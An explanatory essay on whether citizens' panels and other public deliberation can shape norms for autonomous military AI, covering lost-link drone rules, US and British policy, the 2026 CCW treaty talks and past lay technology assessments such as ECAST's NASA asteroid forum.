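# Can Public Deliberation Set Norms for Military AI Autonomy?

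## What would it mean for the public to set norms for military AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search surveillance footage, suggest targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. Governments disagree about how much of this work a machine may do without a person. Officials and diplomats write most of the rules. Public deliberation is one proposal for involving ordinary people, who would get time, evidence and a chance to argue with one another before recommending what the rules should be.

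An operator sends an armed drone towards a truck she has picked out on her screen. Jamming cuts the radio link when the drone is still a kilometre from the truck. The drone could abort the attack and come down in a field, carry on to the truck by tracking it with its camera, or, if the truck has driven off, search for another one like it.

Something close to this happens often in Ukraine. Jamming brings down many drones before they reach their targets, so pilots increasingly rely on software that uses the onboard camera to navigate to the target on its own, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025). Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that strikes without a constant live link have become fairly common. It also relays a much stronger claim from a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that drones in a test had full authority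 to select and kill targets. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially maintains that it fields no such weapons.

Engineers can answer part of the question by measuring how often a weapon's software keeps track of the right truck in rain or smoke, and how often it hits something else. If it hits something else in two strikes out of a hundred, further measurement won't settle whether that is few enough, because aborting a strike can also do harm if the truck is carrying shells for guns that will fire on the operator's own side. Nor will it settle whether a person should be able to call off a killing until the last second, even where the machine errs no more often than a pilot. American policy relies on this kind of judgement. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on such weapons, says that minimising failures means reducing unintended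 attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, but it doesn't give a number for those levels.

American policy on lost links has changed. From 2012, it barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself after losing contact. The 2023 text has no clause on lost links, so its general provisions apply. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator for input. A drone that has lost its link cannot ask, so it would have to stop. Looking for another truck of the same type would make the drone an autonomous weapon, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to select an individual target or a "specific target group", which the new text defines narrowly enough to include a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. Scharre (2023),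 who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, regards that definition as the most significant clarification in the document, writing in *NOTEWORTHY*. Three senior officials would have to approve such a drone before formal development and again before fielding. On this reading, the drone may probably continue to the original truck, but may search for another only if those officials have approved the design. The working group that advises them consists entirely of federal employees and serving military personnel.

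### From suggestion to full autonomy

Most military uses of AI fall somewhere between having a human in charge and having none, though arguments about "killer robots" often treat these as the only two options. A good way to tell the arrangements apart is by what a system does when it loses its communications link with its human operator.

| Arrangement | What the machine and the person do | If the link fails |
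|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Software proposes targets or courses of action; a person accepts or rejects them | The person decides without the software |
| Human approval | The weapon finds and tracks a target but attacks only after a person agrees | It may be able to finish an approved attack, but cannot start another |
| Human supervision | The weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it | Nobody can stop it, unless its designers made it stand down |
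| Full autonomy | The weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody watching | Nothing changes |

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The American definition includes weapons supervised by a human, which seems right because a supervised weapon becomes fully autonomous if it loses its radio link. Most of the drones Ukraine flies do not meet this definition. AI handles much of their target recognition, tracking and last-mile navigation, but *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that these systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own.

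The boundaries between the table's rows are less firm than they look. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the American directive partly supports this complaint. It classes certain "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous only if the crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on, so the same missile would be selecting its own targets if the crew used it carelessly.

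Another objection is that the definition covers the wrong thing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without an operator. This would cover a decision-support system that gradually takes over the decisions, which a rule about drones would miss. But the paper also shows how hard it is to use these terms consistently. It says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia closest, and later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". If specialists are this inconsistent, a panel of citizens would have to spend some of its first day on definitions.

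### Why approval may not be control

A rule that a human must approve every attack doesn't ensure that a human decides, because a person can approve a target without assessing it. An officer who has to clear sixty proposed targets in an hour has one minute for each to look at the image, compare it with a map, ask whether anyone lives in the building and type an answer. If the first forty seemed fine, she will probably check the next twenty less closely. Researchers call this tendency to defer to the machine automation bias.

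Earlier studies of people working with automated systems suggest that someone who monitors a machine loses track of the situation and finds it harder to step in. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) draw on these studies in *Beyond Killer Robots* and write that under time pressure, oversight may be "more formal than meaningful". They argue that the human "in the loop" must understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, be able to intervene, and bear responsibility for the outcome. This is roughly what people mean by meaningful human control, though they still dispute its exact content. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulations. The American one is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a government could use to defend almost any arrangement in the table.

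The useful questions for the public are what the human involved must know, how much time she must have, and whether she can refuse without being punished for being slow. Asking whether a human should be involved at all is seldom useful, because nearly everyone can say yes.

### Norms the public could consider

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct. It may be written into a treaty, law, military policy or contract, or people may follow it without writing it down. Contracts matter more than one might expect. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic rejected changes to a Pentagon contract that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

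The candidates differ a good deal in what they would do to the drone and its truck:

- A ban on some systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want regulation of lethal autonomous weapons or a ban on them. A ban on weapons that select their own targets would stop the drone from hunting for a second truck. It need not stop it from finishing the first attack.
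- A duty of human approval before each attack. Here the drafting matters, because someone has to say when an approval expires. If it lasts until impact, the drone flies on. If it lapses with the link, the drone comes down.
- Limits on targets, places or duration. The 2023 directive has limits of time and area, and Scharre reads them as ruling out any autonomous weapon unbounded in either. It also treats equipment and people differently: some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles escape the special review, but only if they fire at objects. That is an exemption from paperwork, and does not amount to a ban on targeting people.
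- A duty to record and investigate. A US Senate bill would make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill also calls for human judgment without spelling out what that would look like.

A panel could combine these, for example by letting the drone complete its attack within thirty seconds of losing contact, but only against vehicles outside towns, and requiring that the camera footage be kept for an inspector. Lay people could reasonably argue about every part of that rule, though they would need engineers to tell them what the drone can do in thirty seconds.

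### Ways of hearing the public

"Public input" can mean several quite different things. A poll puts the same questions to a sample of people and counts the answers. Jungherr and colleagues, for instance, had 9,000 people in nine countries rate six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and in human control. A poll can represent a whole country cheaply, but respondents answer alone and usually within minutes. An open consultation invites anyone to write in, so most responses come from people and organisations that already care about the issue. Protesters give their views without being invited. In 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees signed a letter against their company's work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone video. Protesters may know the subject well, but they speak only for themselves.

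A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by stratified lottery, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* describes the process. Organisers send invitations at random, then draw a group from those who accept that matches the population on traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and income. Members hear from experts, stakeholders and advocates and question them. An advisory group with mixed views often oversees the material. Members then hold discussions in small groups and in full session, led by facilitators who do not work for the body that commissioned the exercise. Finally, they agree on recommendations or vote on them.

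This takes time and money. In Institute for Government figures drawn from an OECD database, the average citizens' assembly had 85 members, met on nine days over 17 weeks, and cost about £758,000. The smaller citizens' juries averaged 46 members and five days, and cost about £84,000. The lottery also doesn't produce a fully random sample, because people can decline. Stratifying by age and income will not correct for this if those who accept are more hostile to the military, or more favorable to it, than those who decline.

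Participatory technology assessment (pTA) is the broader practice of using organised processes in which lay people or stakeholders assess a technology to inform decisions about it. A mini-public on armed drones would be an example, as would a workshop of engineers, veterans and aid workers.

That definition uses the word "inform," and informing a decision is much less than setting a norm. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee considers a citizens' assembly's recommendations and reports to the government, which may reject any of them but must explain why. Irish assemblies therefore inform those who set the rules. To set a norm in the strict sense, citizens would need a decision that binds officials, such as a referendum on the assembly's proposals. By that standard, the public sets hardly any norms in a representative democracy, on weapons or anything else, and the question would not be worth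 much study. A looser standard seems fairer, under which the public has helped to set a norm if the rule would have been different without the public's involvement and officials cannot quietly drop the result.

### Four tests

Any of these forms of input can be judged by whether the views are well considered, whether they influence decisions, whether the right people take part, and whether the resulting norm lasts.

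Considered views matter because, as Jungherr and colleagues point out, most people encounter military AI only indirectly and rely on mental shortcuts. An exercise passes if participants have heard good evidence from more than one side, had time to question it, and confronted the drawbacks of their preferred rule. They might still ground the drone, knowing that some trucks will then get through. They don't have to agree with the experts or change their minds. A poll that only asks whether killer robots should be legal fails, as does a panel briefed entirely by one ministry or one campaign.

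Influence is harder to establish. The best evidence would be a draft rule written before the exercise and a final text that differs from it in ways officials attribute to the citizens' recommendations. If officials publicly reject the recommendations and give reasons, the exercise earns partial credit. It fails if officials had made up their minds before holding it. Mahr (2026), in *Rethinking participatory technology assessment in security governance*, reports from a literature review that forums tend to approve outcomes fixed in advance when urgency and confidentiality dominate. If a panel recommends what the ministry was already planning, it may have had influence, but nobody has shown it, so the exercise should not pass.

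Who should take part depends on who has a claim on the decision. A lottery among American residents can produce a fair sample of the United States while leaving out everyone who lives where American drones fly. Mahr describes scholars moving from the idea of a single public to that of several publics, each with its own stake. An exercise is inclusive if its organisers can say who has a claim and why, and if those people take part or have someone to speak for them. It fails if the organisers rely on a demographic match with one country instead of making that argument, or if they leave out the views of soldiers who would have to fight under the rule.

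A norm is durable if it survives a new government, a war, or a rival who ignores it. The American directive on autonomous weapons shows that durability can't be assumed. It dates from 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it with substantial changes in 2023. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Some revision is necessary, since a rule written around the sensors of 2012 would become outdated. A norm can be revised and still be durable if changing it requires an open procedure and public reasons, and if forces follow it even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Mahr argues that even successful interventions stay symbolic unless institutions anchor them. A norm can also fail without any change to its wording. Under the 2023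 directive, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and Scharre notes that any one of the approving officials can now request the waiver without the others' agreement.

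## Who decides how autonomous weapons may be used, and where can the public enter?

The rule for what a drone does when it loses its communications link could come from a treaty, a defence ministry's policy, the lawyers who review a new weapon, the officials who buy it, or the orders for a particular operation. Different people decide in each case, and hardly any of them have to listen to members of the public. A treaty would bind the most countries, and talks on one have just reached a turning point.

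### The treaty talks in Geneva

For more than a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on specific types of weapons. National delegations do most of the work in a Group of Governmental Experts. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the group's last mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, so the group did not have to write a treaty. That mandate ended in 2026, and the Review Conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November had to decide what would replace it.

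At the group's final session in September, American and Russian representatives removed several safeguards from the draft text, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which reports on a Washington Post investigation.

Governments came to the November conference with different plans. The legal news site Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate one. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

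News reports say around 100 states support binding rules. The figure seems to come from a count by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Jurist describes that count as 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. Being open to negotiation is a weaker commitment than wanting a ban, so the number of firm supporters may have been smaller.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, which may have influenced his judgments. But his account of the successive drafts is specific, and news agencies report the same outcome.

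- **Monday.** Russia blocked the agenda. The dispute concerned the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak.
- **Thursday evening.** Square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed, surrounded all the operative parts of the proposal. Delegations had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
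- **Friday afternoon.** A new draft appeared on the screen in a closed meeting. It proposed a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate". Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- **Friday night.** Supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. The text became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
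- **Saturday, about 2:00.** The draft now asked states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.
- **Saturday, about 3:30.** "Negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

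The talks ended after four in the morning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

Campaigners emphasized the change of verb, perhaps too much. In 2019, at Russia's urging, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a treaty. The other deletions probably matter more. Without "protocol", nothing commits states to a binding text, and the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" means they aren't committed to limiting any weapon either.

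The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. It works by consensus, so a single government can block any text. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as calling the new mandate "a significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate is a small advance on the old one, because the group must now draft an instrument rather than only list elements of one. The majority also got its two-year timetable instead of the five years the Americans had wanted, but Washington and Moscow conceded nothing on the instrument's legal force.

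### Reasons on both sides, and the veto

Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. The Red Cross says these laws don't sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. Campaigners add that the weapons can behave unpredictably, which raises the risk of fatal errors. Many supporters also think time to agree on a treaty is running out. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

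The United States, Russia and Israel reply that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The American delegation prefers guidelines to binding rules. Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist. ABC News explains the resistance more bluntly, saying that the leading developers of AI weapons want fewer restrictions. A government that expects to gain from these weapons has a reason to find existing law adequate, but its legal argument could still be right. The drone from the opening example is a fair test of whether existing law is sufficient. The law already forbids the drone's operator to attack civilians deliberately and requires her to take precautions, but no article covers how long her approval lasts after the link fails.

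Consensus in the CCW means that a decision passes only if no state objects, so each of the 128 members has a veto. A serious argument for this rule is that a government is more likely to keep taking part if it cannot be outvoted. SIPRI points out that rules on autonomous weapons would have limited effect without the large military powers, and that the expert group is one of the few places where those powers still discuss arms control. The rule's drawback was clear on the last night, when the majority, unable to call a vote, kept weakening its own text to satisfy two states.

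The veto also limits which publics could affect the outcome. If citizens' assemblies in Austria and Brazil had both recommended a binding treaty before the conference, it would have made no difference, because their governments already wanted one. To change the result, public pressure would have had to persuade the governments that objected. Russia was still refusing at three in the morning, so persuading the United States alone would not have been enough.

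Lay people have no channel of their own into the CCW. Campaign groups can observe and lobby, but SIPRI reports that some states have tried over the years to make this harder, for example by excluding them from certain sessions. The crucial November drafts appeared behind closed doors. Groups such as Stop Killer Robots are the closest thing to a public presence and know the subject far better than a new panel of citizens would, but they represent people who already agree with them. A mini-public's recommendation would reach the talks only if a delegation chose to present it.

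### Forums without a veto

The UN General Assembly has 193 members and can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority. In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, passed in 2023, it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and invited views from civil society, scientists and industry. A second resolution in 2024 led to consultations in New York. This process is more open than the one in Geneva, but organisations take part in it rather than ordinary citizens, and Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states. The Assembly could, however, launch treaty negotiations that no single state could block. Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions. Either way, the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

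The summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) are even more open. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in September 2024, and Spain the third, in A Coruña in February 2026. Ministers, diplomats and officers attend, along with companies, academics and campaign groups. The organisers describe REAIM as "a platform for global discussion with all stakeholders", but in practice the stakeholders are people with a professional interest in the subject. Nobody has chosen participants by lottery or asked a group of ordinary residents to assess the closing document.

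SIPRI warns against using REAIM's openness to criticize the CCW, because REAIM has no authority to make law. That seems right, and REAIM's openness is probably connected to this lack of authority, since governments risk little by letting anyone speak at a meeting that cannot commit them to anything. Even so, support for the closing documents has fallen. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed the document in The Hague. In A Coruña, only about 35 of some 85 attending countries endorsed it, and the United States and China did not.

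### American policy

No treaty is in place, so national policy mostly determines how autonomous weapons may be used. In the United States, that policy is the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The president's 90-day deadline for updating it had passed by late September 2026, and it is unclear whether a new version has replaced it. A directive remains in force until the department cancels or supersedes it, so the 2023 text still applies unless a successor has taken effect.

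The Deputy Secretary of Defense signed the 2023 version of the directive, and no law required her to consult the public first. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and take comments on it, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts military functions from this requirement. The public can read the directive but not most of what officials decide under it, such as which weapons they have approved and on what evidence.

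Congress has given itself a modest role. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. These requirements let members object, but only after the Pentagon has acted. A statute could set the rule itself, so the Senate bill on human judgment and incident reports deserves more attention from advocates of public input than another summit does.

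The Pentagon can choose to consult the public on military AI, as it did in 2019. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, held public listening sessions and took written comments while it drafted ethical principles for military AI. The department adopted five principles in February 2020. One requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is directly relevant to a drone that has lost contact with its operator. But the sessions were an open consultation in which anyone who attended could speak, and it is hard to trace any of the principles to a member of the public. Still, the sessions show that secrecy does not prevent the Pentagon from consulting the public on general rules.

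### The British case

Britain has come closer than most countries to asking whether the public should approve of these weapons. Its basic policy, set out by the Ministry of Defence in the June 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry judges what is appropriate, as the US Department of Defense does under its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Parliament did not have to vote on the policy.

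In January 2023 the House of Lords, the UK's unelected upper chamber, appointed a committee on AI in weapon systems, chaired by Lord Lisvane. After hearing from officers, lawyers, engineers, campaigners and others, the committee published *Proceed with Caution* that December. It urged the government to seek, establish and retain public confidence and "democratic endorsement" for its use of AI, especially in autonomous weapons. The committee had noticed that the Ministry of Defence had a policy and ethical principles, but no procedure by which anyone outside government could accept or refuse them.

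The committee looked mostly to Parliament for a remedy. It wanted ministers to improve public understanding of the weapons, set aside enough parliamentary time to discuss them, and give select committees enough information to scrutinise policy. It accepted that some of this information would be sensitive but noted that Parliament has established ways of handling it, and it warned ministers against using secrecy to avoid accountability. It also asked for more openness about the work of the ministry's AI ethics advisory panel.

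The committee also recommended an official definition of autonomous weapons, human control at every stage of a weapon's life, procurement suited to software that keeps changing, and faster progress towards an effective international instrument. It asked the government to lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

Ministers replied in February 2024, welcoming the call for caution and agreeing that public confidence matters. They repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any, but they declined to adopt the definition the committee wanted. This greatly weakens the promise, because without a definition nobody outside the ministry can check whether a given drone breaks it. Ministers also maintained that existing humanitarian law was the right framework and did not support a new binding treaty. The reply gave neither Parliament nor the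 public any decision to make about autonomous weapons.

The Lords debated the report that April, and a general election in July brought in a new government. In November 2024 the ministry published a directive called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which sets out how its staff should apply the ethical principles of 2022 and who must answer for the risks. The directive is more serious than a list of principles and may well make British systems safer, but it did not change who decides how they may be used. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 then called for much greater use of autonomous systems and for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors to weapons by 2027, but there is no deadline for obtaining the democratic endorsement.

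Britain's position on a treaty has shifted a little since its refusal in 2024. Before the November conference, it joined Germany and France in proposing negotiations on an instrument that might or might not be legally binding, according to Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch (Reuters, via The Straits Times). Nobody has shown that the Lords committee caused the shift, and the change of government and a wish to act with Germany and France seem likelier reasons.

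The British episode partly meets the test of influence. Ministers had to answer in public and give reasons, which is more than the Pentagon has to do when it revises its directive. But those deliberating were members of the House of Lords, who heard mostly from experts. A citizens' panel attached to the same committee would have cost little by defence standards, and it could have tested whether informed members of the public endorse the policy.

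### Legal review, procurement and orders

The remaining decisions are made closer to the strike and are less visible to the public. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, requires every state that has joined the protocol to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether it could use the weapon lawfully. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules. Military or ministry lawyers carry out these reviews. Article 36 does not require governments to publish the results, and they seldom do.

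A lawyer reviewing the drone would ask, among other things, whether its camera and software can tell an army truck from a civilian one in the conditions where commanders expect to use it. Lay people have little to add to that assessment, but they could reasonably ask for a summary that includes the test conditions and the error rate. Without these, a citizens' panel would be debating the drone's use without knowing how well it makes that distinction.

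Procurement matters more than it appears to. An official who writes in a specification that a drone must "continue to target after loss of link" has decided much of the moral question, probably years before anyone uses the drone. Suppliers also have some influence, since they can write limits on use into their contracts. Elected representatives have influence through defence budgets. The US Congress authorises and funds defence programmes every year after partly public hearings, though it puts secret programmes in classified annexes. The British Parliament approves defence spending in large blocks and usually examines individual projects only afterwards.

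Germany gives its parliament more control. The Bundestag's budget committee must approve every defence contract worth more than €25 million. In 2018 the governing parties agreed that parliament would decide on arming the Heron TP, an Israeli-made surveillance drone, only after a thorough legal and ethical assessment. The defence ministry held public discussions in 2020, but that December the Social Democrats withheld their consent, arguing in part that the country had not debated the matter enough. The committee released the money to arm the drone in April 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

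The case is only a partial precedent, because those drones have human pilots and the discussions featured politicians, officers and specialists rather than a sample of residents. But it does show that a funding vote can delay a weapon for more than a year while people debate its ethics, and it suggests that a war can end that debate quickly.

Finally, rules of engagement are the orders that set when, where and against whom forces may use force. Political leaders and senior commanders approve them, and usually keep them secret so that an enemy cannot exploit them. These orders will settle how long an approval lasts if neither the law nor the policy does. For example, they might let the drone continue over open country but require it to abort near a town. No lay person sees such an order beforehand, and it is hard to imagine how one could.

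### Where public input could bind someone

Ranked by how far public input could bind anyone, the entry points come out roughly as follows.

1. **Legislation and defence budgets.** An act of parliament that made approval expire with the link would bind ministers and commanders alike, and a later government would need another vote to remove it. A legislature could also require the ministry to convene a mini-public before changing its policy, and to answer the recommendations in writing. No new international agreement is needed for any of this.
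2. **National policy.** A minister could adopt a panel's rule with one signature, and the forces would have to follow it. The next minister could cancel it just as easily. This is the quickest route to influence and a poor one for durability, unless a statute protects the procedure.
3. **Treaty talks.** A protocol would bind more states than any national law and would be harder to abandon. But a lay recommendation must first persuade a government and then, in the CCW, survive the objections of 127 others. A treaty negotiated by majority vote would remove the second obstacle, at the price of leaving out the states that refuse to sign.
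4. **Legal review.** Reviewers can stop an unlawful weapon, but they apply law that others have made. The public could press for disclosure here and should not expect to set the standard.
5. **REAIM.** A citizens' panel could probably get a hearing at a summit more easily than anywhere else on this list. Its recommendations would then join a document that commits nobody.
6. **Rules of engagement.** These bind the operator more directly than anything above them, and the public cannot reach them except by changing the laws and policies within which commanders write them.

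## Has lay deliberation on technology changed policy?

Legislatures and ministries could act on a panel's advice about weapons, but they wouldn't necessarily do so. Outside defence, governments have consulted lay panels on technology for almost forty years, on subjects from gene technology to driverless cars. The record of those panels shows some real influence on policy, but it also contains some wishful thinking, partly because the people who ran the panels wrote much of it.

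### From Danish consensus conferences to ECAST

Denmark's parliament set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to advise it and encourage public debate. In 1987 the board held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and farming. It took the name and format from American medical meetings at which specialists agreed on how to treat a disease, but put lay people on the panel. About fifteen citizens spent two weekends learning about the subject and choosing their questions. They then questioned experts in front of an audience for several days, withdrew to write a joint statement, and presented it to journalists and politicians. Parliament later left genetically modified animals out of the state's first biotechnology research programme, and advocates of the method still cite this as an early success.

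The Netherlands and Britain tried similar methods in the early 1990s, according to *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021). The United States took them up later. Congress had lost its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and in 2010 academics, museum educators and policy researchers proposed a network, Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), to fill part of the gap. By 2021 ECAST had run 40 deliberations with about 2,100 people in 18 American cities. Kaplan and her co-authors belong to the network, but they are fairly frank about what went wrong.

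An ECAST project takes between 18 months and three years, and most of that time goes on preparation. The organisers begin with problem framing, in which they ask groups of 15 to 20 residents about their hopes and worries with almost no briefing, so a group on driverless cars starts by talking about transport in general. The residents hear what specialists worry about only later. A workshop of experts and interest groups then helps to choose the questions, and a committee with mixed views checks the background material.

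The citizen deliberation lasts one day, whereas citizens' assemblies usually meet over several weekends. Some 80 to 100 people from one city or state, usually paid $100 each, meet at a museum or university, having received an information pack two weeks earlier. They sit at tables of six to eight with a neutral facilitator, watch a short video on each topic, discuss it, and write down their choices and reasons, both as a table and individually. The organisers try to keep out anyone who works or campaigns on the subject, because such people tend to dominate a table and officials already hear from them.

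In the last phase, results integration, researchers count the votes, sort the written reasons into themes, and present early findings at a workshop to experts and officials, who say what they would like analysed further. ECAST added the workshop after learning that technical managers often don't know what to do with several hundred handwritten explanations.

### Three measures of influence

*Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020) reviews 131 publications on how mini-publics affect policy and finds that researchers measure three different things. Of these publications, 105 discuss congruence (whether later decisions match the recommendations), 128 discuss consideration (whether politicians, officials or the wider public took any notice), and only 16 discuss structural change (whether authorities made policy differently afterwards).

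Congruence between recommendations and policy is the easiest evidence of influence to check and the most misleading. After a deliberative poll on energy in Canada, government policy was in line with what the participants had recommended. But Johnson studied how the policy came about and found that politicians and interest groups had reached it by bargaining, and that the poll had made very little difference. To show that a deliberation influenced policy, a researcher needs to know what officials were planning beforehand, who read the results, and what would probably have happened without them.

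Consideration comes closer to influence, because people have to read advice before it can influence them. In Alberta, a local panel on energy and climate got almost no press coverage, yet the council and its staff studied its recommendations carefully. By contrast, the organisers of an Austrian consensus conference sent its recommendations to parliament, which did not debate them, and nobody referred to the event after the closing ceremony. Consideration is still weaker than influence, since officials can read a report carefully and then do what they had already planned.

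The third measure gets the least attention, although it bears most on whether a norm lasts. Jacquet and Van der Does cite a study by Watanabe that credits a Japanese mini-public with contributing to the government's 2012 decision to phase out nuclear power. The party that won the election that December abandoned the phase-out, so a researcher who stopped looking in the autumn would have counted a short-lived decision as a success.

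### NASA's asteroid forum

The decision ECAST worked on for NASA resembles the choices a defence ministry faces more closely than most cases do. NASA, an agency full of engineers, was considering two designs, each with technical drawbacks, and the choice depended partly on what people thought the mission was for.

NASA wanted to bring a piece of an asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could study it. Option A was to wrap an inflatable bag around a whole asteroid about ten metres across. Option B was to land on a much larger asteroid and use robotic arms to pick a boulder of one to three metres off its surface. Option A would probably bring back more material, but nobody could be sure in advance what the asteroid was made of or even how big it was. Option B gave NASA a better choice of target but required a harder manoeuvre.

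ECAST held its forum in Phoenix on 8 November 2014, with 98 people, and in Boston a week later, with 88. Participants discussed the mission for one hour of a day that also covered asteroid detection, asteroid deflection and travel to Mars. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that 76% of the 179 people who voted on the mission chose the boulder, with 91% support in Boston and 62% in Phoenix. Of the 27 tables, 21 chose the boulder, four chose the bag, and two could not agree. Kaplan and colleagues later described the preference in Boston as "nearly unanimous".

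The background material may have shaped these votes. Participants often repeated its claim that the boulder would do more for planetary defence, the effort to protect the Earth from impacts. It also listed the two options at about the same cost, but in December Robert Lightfoot, the NASA official making the choice, told reporters that the boulder would cost $100 million more (Davis, 2014, *NASA Delays Asteroid Redirect Mission Concept Selection until 2015*). Some participants might have voted differently had they known, though the margin was wide.

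The sessions on planetary defence offer better evidence of thinking. When the organisers first asked who should be in charge of detecting asteroids, most people wanted an international partnership led by the United States. After working through scenarios in which the options included blowing up an asteroid with a nuclear weapon, many moved towards an international consortium with NASA as a member. In the first scenario, 27 written comments touched on who should govern the response, and 26 of them concerned the nuclear option. Tomblin and colleagues suggest that the shift likely happened because imagining the weapon's use made people care more about who would control it, which seems a good explanation.

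The results reached NASA before it made its decision. ECAST sent an interim report on 1 December, and NASA staff briefed the managers on 10 December. Lightfoot met the two design teams on the 16th and put off the decision the next day, saying that he needed more detail. He had weighed the mission's complexity, its navigation and how much the spacecraft would have to do by itself, and he already found the boulder more intriguing as a way to advance technology. In March 2015 NASA chose the boulder. JPL's *NASA Announces Next Steps on Journey to Mars* (2015) gives technical reasons and does not mention the forum. In Scientific American's *NASA Chooses a Boulder as the Next Destination for Its Astronauts*, Lightfoot explained the choice by saying that the boulder offered more operational flexibility.

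NASA's decision matched the public's vote, and managers had seen the vote beforehand. *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, published by ASU News at the university that led the project, reports both facts and leaves readers to infer that the vote influenced the decision. The people involved were more careful in a later account, Farooque and Kessler (2023), *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* Kessler, who ran the NASA programme that paid for the forum, says that the public's votes were not among the final decision criteria, although the agency's leaders asked for a summary of them. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, says that the forum was not the deciding factor but was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold". He had also expected people to choose the boulder, because he thought it was the logical choice.

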